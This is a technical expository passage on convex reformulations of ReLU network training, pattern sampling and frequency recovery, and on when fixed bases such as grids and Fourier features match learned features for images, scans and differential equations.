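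To recover the network, each nonzero vᵢ is turned into a unit with hidden weights vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and output weight √‖vᵢ‖. Each nonzero wᵢ is converted the same way, but with a negative output weight. The network therefore needs at least as many units as the solution has nonzero vectors, and Pilanci and Ergen show that some solution has at most n + 1. If the network has too few units, solving the convex problem no longer solves the training problem, but the convex minimum is still a lower bound on the network's loss, so it limits how far a trained network's loss can be above the best possible.

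The group lasso handles all the patterns in a single convex problem, whereas the algorithm by Arora and colleagues solves a separate one for each combination of patterns. For the three Edinburgh points, with the shift as a second weight in each unit, the group lasso problem has five useful patterns and 20 unknowns.

### A three-point example

Zeger and Pilanci illustrate the method with the inputs (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0), and no shift. Only four of the eight possible activity patterns can occur, because (3, 3) is a positive multiple of (2, 2), so a unit is active at both or at neither. The unit can be active at all three points, only the first two, only the third, or none. The pattern with no active points contributes nothing, so the other three, with two signs each, give six groups of two unknowns.

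They leave the measured outputs unspecified. Suppose these are 2, 3 and −1, and β = 0.1. The minimum then has two nonzero groups:

- The positive group for the first two points is (0, 0.99).
- The negative group for the third point is (0.86, −0.86).

The second group has length 1.21, whose square root is 1.10, so its unit has hidden weights (0.78, −0.78) and output weight −1.10. Writing x1 and x2 for the two inputs, the whole network is

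f(x) = 0.99·σ(x2) − 0.86·σ(x1 − x2).

Its outputs are 1.98, 2.98 and −0.86, and the errors are 0.015, 0.023 and −0.141. If we scale the two units to have hidden weights of length 1, the inner products of their outputs with the errors are 0.1 and −0.1. No other unit scaled this way has an inner product above 0.1 in absolute value, which confirms that this is the global minimum. If we raise β to 1, the second unit disappears and only 0.92·σ(x2) remains.

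Both units lie on the edge of their cones because their weighted sums are exactly zero at the points where they are inactive. So they also satisfy the constraints for the pattern in which all three points are active, and that pattern alone would have been enough.

### How many patterns there are

With two inputs and no shift, each data point defines a line through the origin in the space of hidden weights, and a unit switches on or off at that point when its weights cross the line. If no two of these lines coincide, 1,000 points give 1,000 lines, which cut the plane into 2,000 wedges, one for each pattern. With d inputs, n points in general position have

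2·[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + ... + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

patterns, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Inputs | Patterns for 1,000 points | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 999,002 | about 6 million |
| 10 | about 5 × 10²¹ | about 10²³ |

Pilanci and Ergen bound the computation by a constant times d³r³(n/r)^(3r), where r is the rank of the data, the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. For fixed r, this is polynomial in n. They point out that r is small in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to every part of an image. But even 3 × 3 patches of a single-channel image can have r = 9, and 1,000 such patches in general position have about 5 × 10¹⁹ patterns.

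The proof that training is NP-hard even with two inputs is consistent with this result because it concerns networks with no penalty and a limited number of units. Zeger and Pilanci say weight decay avoids the hardness, but the network must also be wide enough, because the group lasso may need more units than a narrower network has.

The group lasso also shows that the search for the next unit was hard because of the number of patterns. Within any one pattern, the inner product r·φ is linear in the hidden weights, so finding the best unit is a convex problem.

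### Sampling the patterns

In practice, one draws random hidden weights, records the patterns they produce, and solves the group lasso with only those patterns. This restricted problem is still convex, but its minimum may be higher than that of the full problem.

*The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) calculates how many draws are enough to find every pattern, at which point the sampled problem is exact. The number depends on the narrowest cone, because random weights rarely land in it. In the three-point example, a draw from a normal distribution gives the all-active pattern with probability 3/8 and each of the other two useful patterns with probability 1/8, so about 40 draws find all three with 99% probability. Finding every pattern is impossible in practice when there are 5 × 10²¹ of them.

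They also propose simplifying the data first by replacing the inputs with a rank-k approximation. They use the approximation's smaller set of patterns but fit the original data. For squared error, they guarantee that the objective is at most (1 + s/β)² times its minimum, where s, the largest singular value the approximation discards, measures the variation lost. The guarantee is weak when β is small. In their test, s = 1 and β = 0.1, so the guaranteed factor was 121, although the actual result was closer to the minimum.

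Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, prove a guarantee for far fewer patterns. They assume that the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and that the number of data points, n, is large and a fixed multiple of the input dimension. If the network is wide enough for the exact reformulation, then with high probability a number of random patterns proportional to log n gives an objective within a factor of C·√(log 2n) of the network's minimum.

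The constants in the proof are large. For 1,000 data points with 1,000 inputs, the proof requires about 7,400 patterns and guarantees a training objective within a factor of about 7,000 of the optimum. It does not guarantee accuracy on new data. Practical results can be much better. In an experiment with 300 points and 10 inputs, Kim and Pilanci estimated that the full problem had roughly 30¹⁰ variables, yet a sampled version with about 30 units reached a low objective.

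They also use the result to prove that a stationary point reached by an ordinary gradient method has an objective within the same kind of factor, provided fewer than half of the randomly chosen starting patterns change during training. This assumption resembles lazy training, although the weights can still move within their cones.

Sampling loses some of the advantages of the infinite list. Once we draw the patterns, the features are fixed functions such as "the third input if g·x ≥ 0, and zero otherwise", where g is a random vector. If we also drop the cone constraints, as some solvers do, the model is an ordinary basis expansion and the earlier lower bounds apply. For example, halving the average error on three-bit parities of 100 bits takes at least 809 patterns, because each pattern provides only 100 of the 80,850 features required.

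With the cone constraints, the directions of the recovered network's ReLU units can still adapt to the measured outputs. But each direction must stay in its cone, and the cones usually narrow as the number of data points grows.

### Recovering unknown frequencies

When the features are waves, searching for a missing one means searching over a single number, the frequency, and a convex program can cover all frequencies at once. The program finds the mixture of waves that matches the samples with the smallest total amplitude. Minimizing this total amounts to putting a total-variation penalty on a measure over frequencies.

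Candès and Fernandez-Granda proved in 2014 that such a program recovers the frequencies and amplitudes exactly if the frequencies are far enough apart. They stated the result for locating sharp spikes from low-frequency measurements, which is the same problem with time and frequency exchanged. Their proof applies to at least 257 noise-free, equally spaced samples, with any two frequencies differing by at least about four cycles over the whole window. Fernandez-Granda later reduced the required difference to about two and a half cycles for larger numbers of samples.

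On a window from −T to T, four cycles correspond to a frequency difference of 4π/T, which is about 2.5 for T = 5 and 0.25 for T = 50. A longer window therefore lets the program separate closer frequencies, but it made the search harder for gradient descent.

Checking that no wave is missing requires checking that a certain sum of waves doesn't exceed a limit at any frequency. This is an infinite number of conditions, but a classical result reduces them to a single condition, that a finite matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Problems with this kind of condition are called semidefinite programs, and standard solvers can handle them. For ReLUs with many inputs, there is no comparably small description of the conditions.

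Tang, Bhaskar, Shah and Recht showed in 2013 that a random subset of the samples is enough, with high probability, if the waves have random phases and satisfy a similar separation condition. The subset's size is proportional to the number of waves, apart from logarithmic factors.

When two frequencies are too close, the mixture with the smallest total amplitude may be the wrong one. Two waves with nearly equal frequencies and opposite signs almost cancel, and smaller waves with more widely spaced frequencies can produce the same weak signal with less total amplitude. If the two frequencies differ by less than one cycle over the window, the program always fails for such a pair, even without noise. To certify the right answer, the sum of waves used in the check would have to swing from its upper limit to its lower limit faster than its fastest component allows.

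If the frequencies are separated by more than one cycle but less than the proven threshold, success depends on the amplitudes and phases. If all the amplitudes are positive and there are not too many waves, the program recovers them from exact data however close their frequencies are, but estimates of close frequencies are very sensitive to noise.

A fixed list of frequencies also appears in one kind of neural network. Pilanci and Ergen consider two-layer networks without activation functions whose hidden layer applies circular convolutions, which slide a filter around the input as if the input's ends were joined. With weight decay, training such a network is equivalent to a lasso over the discrete Fourier features of the input. On a small set of images, all five gradient descent runs reached the minimum of the convex problem and found almost the same filters.

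### Experiments with convex training

In one of two forecasting experiments, Zeger and Pilanci trained two-layer ReLU networks to predict trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange from the previous five time steps of three market measures, using 4,276 training samples. Convex training gave the lowest validation error overall and the same result every time, while the results of two gradient methods varied across five random starts.

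In the other experiment, Ergen and Pilanci predicted the next voltage in a heart recording from the previous three. The network had 50 units, and the dataset had 2,393 samples. Stochastic gradient descent did not reach the minimum objective at any of the learning rates they tried, and its test predictions were worse than the convex method's. This case favours the convex method because, with only three inputs, the number of patterns is manageable.

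The advantage shrinks as networks become wider. On a data set of five points, Ergen and Pilanci found that gradient descent often got stuck with 8 units but reached the minimum in more runs with 15 and 50. On 90 small data sets from a standard collection, the gap between the two methods also narrowed as the number of units grew.

They also compared two-layer networks on image classification, using sampled patterns for the convex version. In some runs, they first transformed the images with features obtained by clustering, which doesn't use the labels.

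| Data set | Clustered features | Ordinary training | Convex training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 77.7% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 92.6% | 93.3% |

These are the highest test accuracies each method achieved. On CIFAR-10, the clustered features raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, while convex training raised it by 3 to 4. The best result is still below the 89.7% that Chizat and colleagues obtained by training a deep convolutional network in the ordinary way. The gain from convex training may not come only from better optimisation, because the convex version used a different penalty, which split the task into a separate problem for each class.

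### Deeper networks

The group lasso extends to some deeper networks, but not to standard ones. Pilanci and Ergen use duality to derive a convex problem whose minimum is a lower bound on the training objective. This bound is exact for two-layer networks that are wide enough. For standard deeper networks, Zeger and Pilanci report a gap between the bound and the minimum training objective, even without activation functions.

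The gap disappears for parallel networks, which sum the outputs of several separate deep networks. Training a three-layer parallel ReLU network can be written explicitly as a group lasso. Its penalty is based on the product of the weights along each path from an input to the output. The groups correspond to combinations of activation patterns in the two hidden layers, so their number grows even faster than for two-layer networks.

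Other convex formulations cover standard deep networks, but the resulting problems are infinite or very large. Zeger and Pilanci describe an extension of the mean-field view to several layers, which leads to a convex problem with infinitely many unknowns. They also describe a method by Bienstock and colleagues that rounds the weights and data to a limited number of bits and turns training into a linear program. The program's size grows linearly with the number of data points but exponentially with the number of inputs, and for deep networks it is too large to solve in practice.

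## On real signals and equations, when does a fixed basis do as well as a learned one?

A fixed basis often does as well as a learned one when the signal has two or three inputs and little detail finer than the basis can resolve. Learned features tend to do better on shapes with sharp edges, and a fixed grid becomes impractical with many inputs. Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025) compared the two approaches on pictures, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes in *Grids Often Outperform Implicit Neural Representations*.

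### A grid is a fixed basis

A network can store a picture by learning to map any point's coordinates to the brightness there. The simplest alternative is to store numbers on a regular grid and interpolate between them. In one dimension, if the grid values are 2 at x = 0 and 6 at x = 1, linear interpolation at x = 0.25 gives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.

The weights 0.75 and 0.25 depend only on the position, so each grid value is a coefficient that multiplies a fixed tent-shaped feature peaking at its grid point. Fitting the grid values by least squares is a convex problem. It is also well conditioned if the data are dense and evenly spaced. The Gram matrix of the tents then has a condition number of at most about 4, however fine the grid, compared with 1.6 × 10¹³ for ten monomials. In two dimensions, Kim and Fridovich-Keil used a smoother interpolation that combines the 16 nearest grid values.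 In three dimensions, they used linear interpolation between the 8 nearest.

For noisy or incomplete data, they added a total-variation penalty, which in its simplest form is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring grid values. This is a lasso penalty on the differences, so the problem stays convex. The penalty is the same for a rise from 0 to 1 whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of 0.1. If the differences were squared, the penalty for the jump would be ten times that for the gradual rise, which would blur edges.

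### Grids against networks

Kim and Fridovich-Keil gave each method between 10,000 and 3 million parameters. The networks included SIREN, which uses a sine as its activation function; WIRE, which uses a short burst of waves; and a network that takes fixed Fourier features as input. Two hybrids, GA-Planes and Instant-NGP, store learned features on grids and decode them with a small network.

The scores are in decibels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the score is −10·log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so 20 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 and 40 to 0.01. These are the results with 100,000 parameters:

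| Signal | Grid | Fourier network | SIREN | WIRE | GA-Planes | Instant-NGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered noise | 55.8 | 44.7 | 32.9 | 39.1 | 43.7 | 32.8 |
| CT scans | 41.1 | 23.2 | 8.1 | 21.1 | 33.2 | 18.9 |
| Noisy photographs | 25.0 | 24.4 | 20.9 | 24.1 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| Clean photographs | 27.3 | 28.9 | 22.1 | 27.7 | 29.8 | 24.7 |
| Discs | 26.4 | 38.0 | 19.9 | 26.9 | 52.7 | 65.5 |
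| Solid 3D dragon | 21.4 | 15.6 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 41.5 | 12.1 |

The filtered noise is random noise with all waves above a cut-off frequency removed. The sampling theorem requires more than two grid points per cycle, so a grid with 100 points per side can represent waves of up to about 50 cycles. With a grid of this size, the score dropped from 50.9 to 26.6 between two neighbouring cut-off frequencies. At the highest cut-off, every method with 10,000 parameters scored between 16.6 and 16.9. Such a signal contains many independent waves, so it has little structure that learned features could capture.

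The results for photographs are less clear-cut. Kim and Fridovich-Keil describe the grid as the best method, but GA-Planes and the Fourier network both beat it on average at 100,000 and 300,000 parameters. With a million parameters, the grid scored 149.7 and the Fourier network 44.1. Each photograph has about 200,000 pixels with three colour values each, so a grid of that size can store every value. In a test of enlarging a photograph fourfold in each direction, the best scores of the grid and the Fourier network differed by only 0.3.

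### Scans and noisy pictures

A CT scanner measures how much X-rays weaken along many lines through the body. After a standard conversion, each measurement is a sum of image values along a line. When the image is represented on a grid, this sum is linear in the grid values, so reconstructing the image is still a convex problem.

Each of seven scans had only about 30% as many measurements as pixels, so many images fit the data. The grid scored 41.1 and the best alternative, GA-Planes, scored 33.2. But only the grid had a total-variation penalty, which helps choose among those images, so part of its lead may come from the penalty rather than the basis. A network could use the same penalty on its output, but its training would still be non-convex.

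The grid's advantage was smaller on noisy photographs. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the best scores across all sizes were 25.7 for the grid, 25.1 for GA-Planes and 24.4 for the Fourier network. With 3 million parameters, the Fourier network scored 20.8, close to the 20 that the noisy photograph itself would score, so it had fit most of the noise along with the picture.

### Sharp edges

A black-and-white shape is hard for a grid because interpolation blurs its edges. A two-dimensional grid with n cells per side has n² cells, but a smooth outline crosses only a number proportional to n, and the errors are mostly in those cells. The mean squared error therefore falls roughly as 1/n. Ten times as many parameters make n about 3.2 times as large, which should raise the score by 5 decibels. On the discs, the grid's score rose from 21.3 to 26.4 decibels when the number of parameters grew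 from 10,000 to 100,000.

In three dimensions, a surface crosses about n² of the n³ cells, so the error again falls in proportion to 1/n. But ten times as many parameters make n only about 2.2 times as large, which should add 3.3 decibels. On the dragon, the grid gained 3.8 decibels. GA-Planes scored higher there with 10,000 parameters (24.2 decibels) than the grid did with 300,000 (23.8 decibels).

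GA-Planes stores features along lines and on coarser planes and volumes, multiplies some of them together, and decodes the result with a ReLU network. Multiplying features can save parameters. For example, a picture of a white rectangle on a black background is a function of x multiplied by a function of y, each equal to 1 inside a range and 0 outside it. In a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image, storing the two functions takes 2,000 numbers, while storing every pixel takes a million.

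The products make the fit non-convex, for the same reason that the loss (aw − 1)² is non-convex. If a model adds the function of x and the function of y instead of multiplying them, the fit is convex, but the model can't represent the rectangle. On any box with sides parallel to the axes, an additive function has the same sum over each pair of opposite corners. If one corner is inside the rectangle and the other three are in the black region, those sums would have to be 1 and 0. Adding a coarse two-dimensional grid to the model keeps the problem convex, but the edges are only as sharp as the grid allows.

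Learned features don't always do better than a fixed basis on shapes. With 100,000 parameters, the Fourier network and Instant-NGP both did worse than the grid on the solid dragon. The dragon is only one object, so we can't tell much from these results about how much the ranking varies between shapes.

### Training time and tuning

The grid was the fastest method to train and evaluate, and WIRE took about ten times as long as the next slowest. The two-dimensional grid computes each pixel from 16 stored values, whatever the grid's size, while a SIREN with a million parameters uses nearly all of its parameters. The hybrids were in between.

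Convexity also made the grid easier to tune. On a star-shaped test image, a grid with 100,000 parameters scored 19.37 at each of four learning rates between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.0001 it scored only 6.29, probably because the steps were too small to reach the minimum in the available time. The Fourier network beat the grid on this image, scoring up to 23.77, but its score fell to 6.36 at the two highest learning rates.

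Kim and Fridovich-Keil tuned every method on the star image and then kept most settings fixed, which may have put some networks at a disadvantage:

- The Fourier network always received 2,000 features. With a budget of 10,000 parameters, this left only three units in each hidden layer.
- It ran with a learning rate of 0.001 throughout. On the star image with 300,000 parameters, 0.005 would have raised its score from 25.7 to 28.1.
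- SIREN's average score on photographs fell from 23.9 with 30,000 parameters to 11.2 with 3 million. A larger SIREN can reproduce a smaller one by setting the extra weights to zero, so the problem was training and not a lack of capacity.

Better tuning might therefore narrow some of the gaps, but it is unlikely to reverse the result on filtered noise, where the grid led by 11 decibels at 100,000 parameters.

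### A network on top of fixed Fourier features

Networks that receive raw coordinates tend to learn the slowly varying parts of a signal first and miss fine detail. *Dynamic Reconstruction of Ultrasound-Derived Flow Fields With Physics-Informed Neural Fields* (Patel, Kreusser and Fraser, 2025) describes a common remedy that Tancik and colleagues proposed in 2020, which replaces the coordinates with random Fourier features (the sines and cosines with randomly drawn frequencies described earlier). The paper uses a version with several frequency scales to reconstruct blood flow from noisy and incomplete measurements.

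Here these features feed hidden layers, rather than a single weighted sum as in a kernel approximation, so training is non-convex even though the frequencies are fixed.

The hidden layers can also create new frequencies. Squaring cos ωx gives (1 + cos 2ωx)/2, and multiplying two waves gives waves at the sum and difference of their frequencies. A network with fixed input frequencies can still learn some new ones, which may be why training the input frequencies often makes little difference.

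### Fixed against trained frequencies

*Projected Sobolev Natural Gradient Descent for Efficient Neural Network Solution* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and trained frequencies directly. It used a neural network to find the lowest-energy state of the Gross–Pitaevskii equation, which describes a gas of ultracold atoms that share one quantum state. The atoms were in a two-dimensional periodic potential, and the network received 32 random Fourier frequencies.

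Training the frequencies reduced the residual, which measures how badly the result violates the equation, by about a factor of three. The median energy error hardly changed, at 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ with fixed frequencies and 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with trained ones. Each epoch took about 12% longer when the frequencies were trained.

The number of frequencies mattered at least as much as whether they were trained. With trained frequencies, the median residual was 0.021 with 8 frequencies, 0.023 with 16, 0.083 with 32 and 0.042 with 64. Going from 32 frequencies to 8 reduced the residual about fourfold, which was more than training the frequencies did. Each setting had only three runs.

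On a smooth problem with eight inputs, Fourier features raised the residual from 0.0003 with raw coordinates to 0.0011 with 16 frequencies and 0.0028 with 32, while the energy barely changed. Bao and colleagues explain that the solution has little high-frequency content, so the extra frequencies aren't needed and may make the last stage of training harder.

Cirrincione and Grassia (2026), in *When is the combined load identifiable from a stress-intensity profile?*, trained a network to predict how strongly a load acts at each point along the edge of a crack in a metal part. The network received Fourier features whose frequencies started evenly spaced and could change during training. Training changed the spread of the frequencies by less than 1%. They conclude that fixed frequencies are enough for such smooth profiles.

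This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because a frequency can stay almost unchanged during training even if it is a poor one. As the sine-wave example showed, the gradient can be almost zero when a frequency is far from a useful value. The network was more accurate than a random forest, a standard method based on decision trees, for two types of load. For bending, which produces the steepest profiles, the network's error was 0.275 and the random forest's was 0.103. More suitable frequencies might have reduced the network's error for bending, but the study doesn't test this.

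### Solving differential equations

To solve a differential equation with a basis expansion, one chooses coefficients that make the equation hold as nearly as possible at a set of points. If the equation is linear, this is an ordinary least-squares problem. For u″ = −g, for example, the error at a point x is

c1·φ1″(x) + ... + cp·φp″(x) + g(x),

which is affine in the coefficients. The features can be sines, polynomials or the hidden units of a network with frozen random weights.

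Suppose −u″ = g, where g(x) = 3 sin x + 8 sin 2x, and u must be zero at 0 and π. Differentiating sin kx twice multiplies it by −k², so the solution is u = 3 sin x + 2 sin 2x.

Fixed features don't guarantee a convex problem if the equation is nonlinear. Solitary waves, which keep their shape as they travel, can satisfy Q″ = Q − Q³. One solution is φ(x) = √2/cosh x. Suppose we are lucky enough to have this exact solution as our only feature, so that Q = c·φ. The equation's error is then (c³ − c)·φ³, and the squared error is proportional to

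c²(1 − c²)².

This is zero at c = −1, 0 and 1 and has peaks near c = ±0.58. Gradient descent from c = 0.5 with small steps therefore ends at the zero function, even though the basis is perfect. An equation with several solutions can be hard to solve with any basis.

In *Soliton Profiles in 1D*, Haight, Rodriguez and Roudenko (2026) tested several neural solvers on this equation and two with higher powers. The networks were less accurate and less efficient than the Petviashvili iteration, a classical method for solitary waves. For the cubic equation, a network trained with a quasi-Newton method reached a relative error of 0.6% in 15 seconds on a laptop, while one trained with the Gauss–Newton method reached 0.01% in about 75 minutes. Haight and colleagues chose the networks' settings by comparing the results with the exact cubic solution, which gave the networks an advantage they would not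 have in practice.

A small training loss did not always mean a correct solution. With a different damping setting, the Gauss–Newton method reached a loss of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ on the cubic equation, but the relative error was 141%. The network had added a second wave further along. The equation is the same at every position, so a shifted wave is also a solution, and two waves far apart satisfy it almost exactly. The size of the error fits this explanation. The computation covered only the right half of the true wave, and a whole extra wave has twice the squared size of that half, so the relative error is √2, or 141%. The same error could occur with a fixed basis that can represent both waves.

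### When theory supplies the basis

The crack study also contains a problem in which physics supplies the features. In a part that deforms elastically, the effects of several loads add up. If K_T, K_B and K_P are the profiles along the crack for tension, bending and pressure from a pin, a combined load gives

K = α·K_T + β·K_B + γ·K_P.

The three fractions are non-negative and sum to one, so recovering them from a measured profile by least squares is a convex problem with three features. Learning other features would not help, because for a known part these three describe every possible combination.

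Even so, the answer can be unreliable if the three profiles are too similar. Cirrincione and Grassia measured this with the condition number of the profile table, after accounting for the fractions summing to one. Its median was about 20 over 4,000 crack geometries, but it exceeded 50 for about 30% of them. In those cases, quite different loads can produce almost the same profile. A better optimiser would not help, because the data contain too little information to tell the loads apart.

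The two approaches can also work together. For a new geometry, a trained network predicts the three profiles, and the convex fit then finds the load. But errors in the predicted profiles carry over into the fit, and the network predicted the bending profile least accurately.

### More inputs

A grid with 100 points along each axis would need 10¹⁶ values for eight inputs. Bao and colleagues solved the Gross–Pitaevskii equation with four to eight inputs, using the same hidden layers each time, and the running time and memory hardly changed.

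Their network also had prior knowledge built in, since it multiplied a trainable Gaussian by a learned correction. The potential in the eight-input problem was quadratic, and the exact ground state in a quadratic potential is a Gaussian when the atoms don't interact. The Gaussian factor may therefore have supplied much of the answer. Bao and colleagues caution that a network of fixed width may not be enough for other problems with many inputs.

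In problems with few enough inputs for a traditional solver, the trained network also served as the solver's starting point, which reduced the number of iterations needed to reach high precision.
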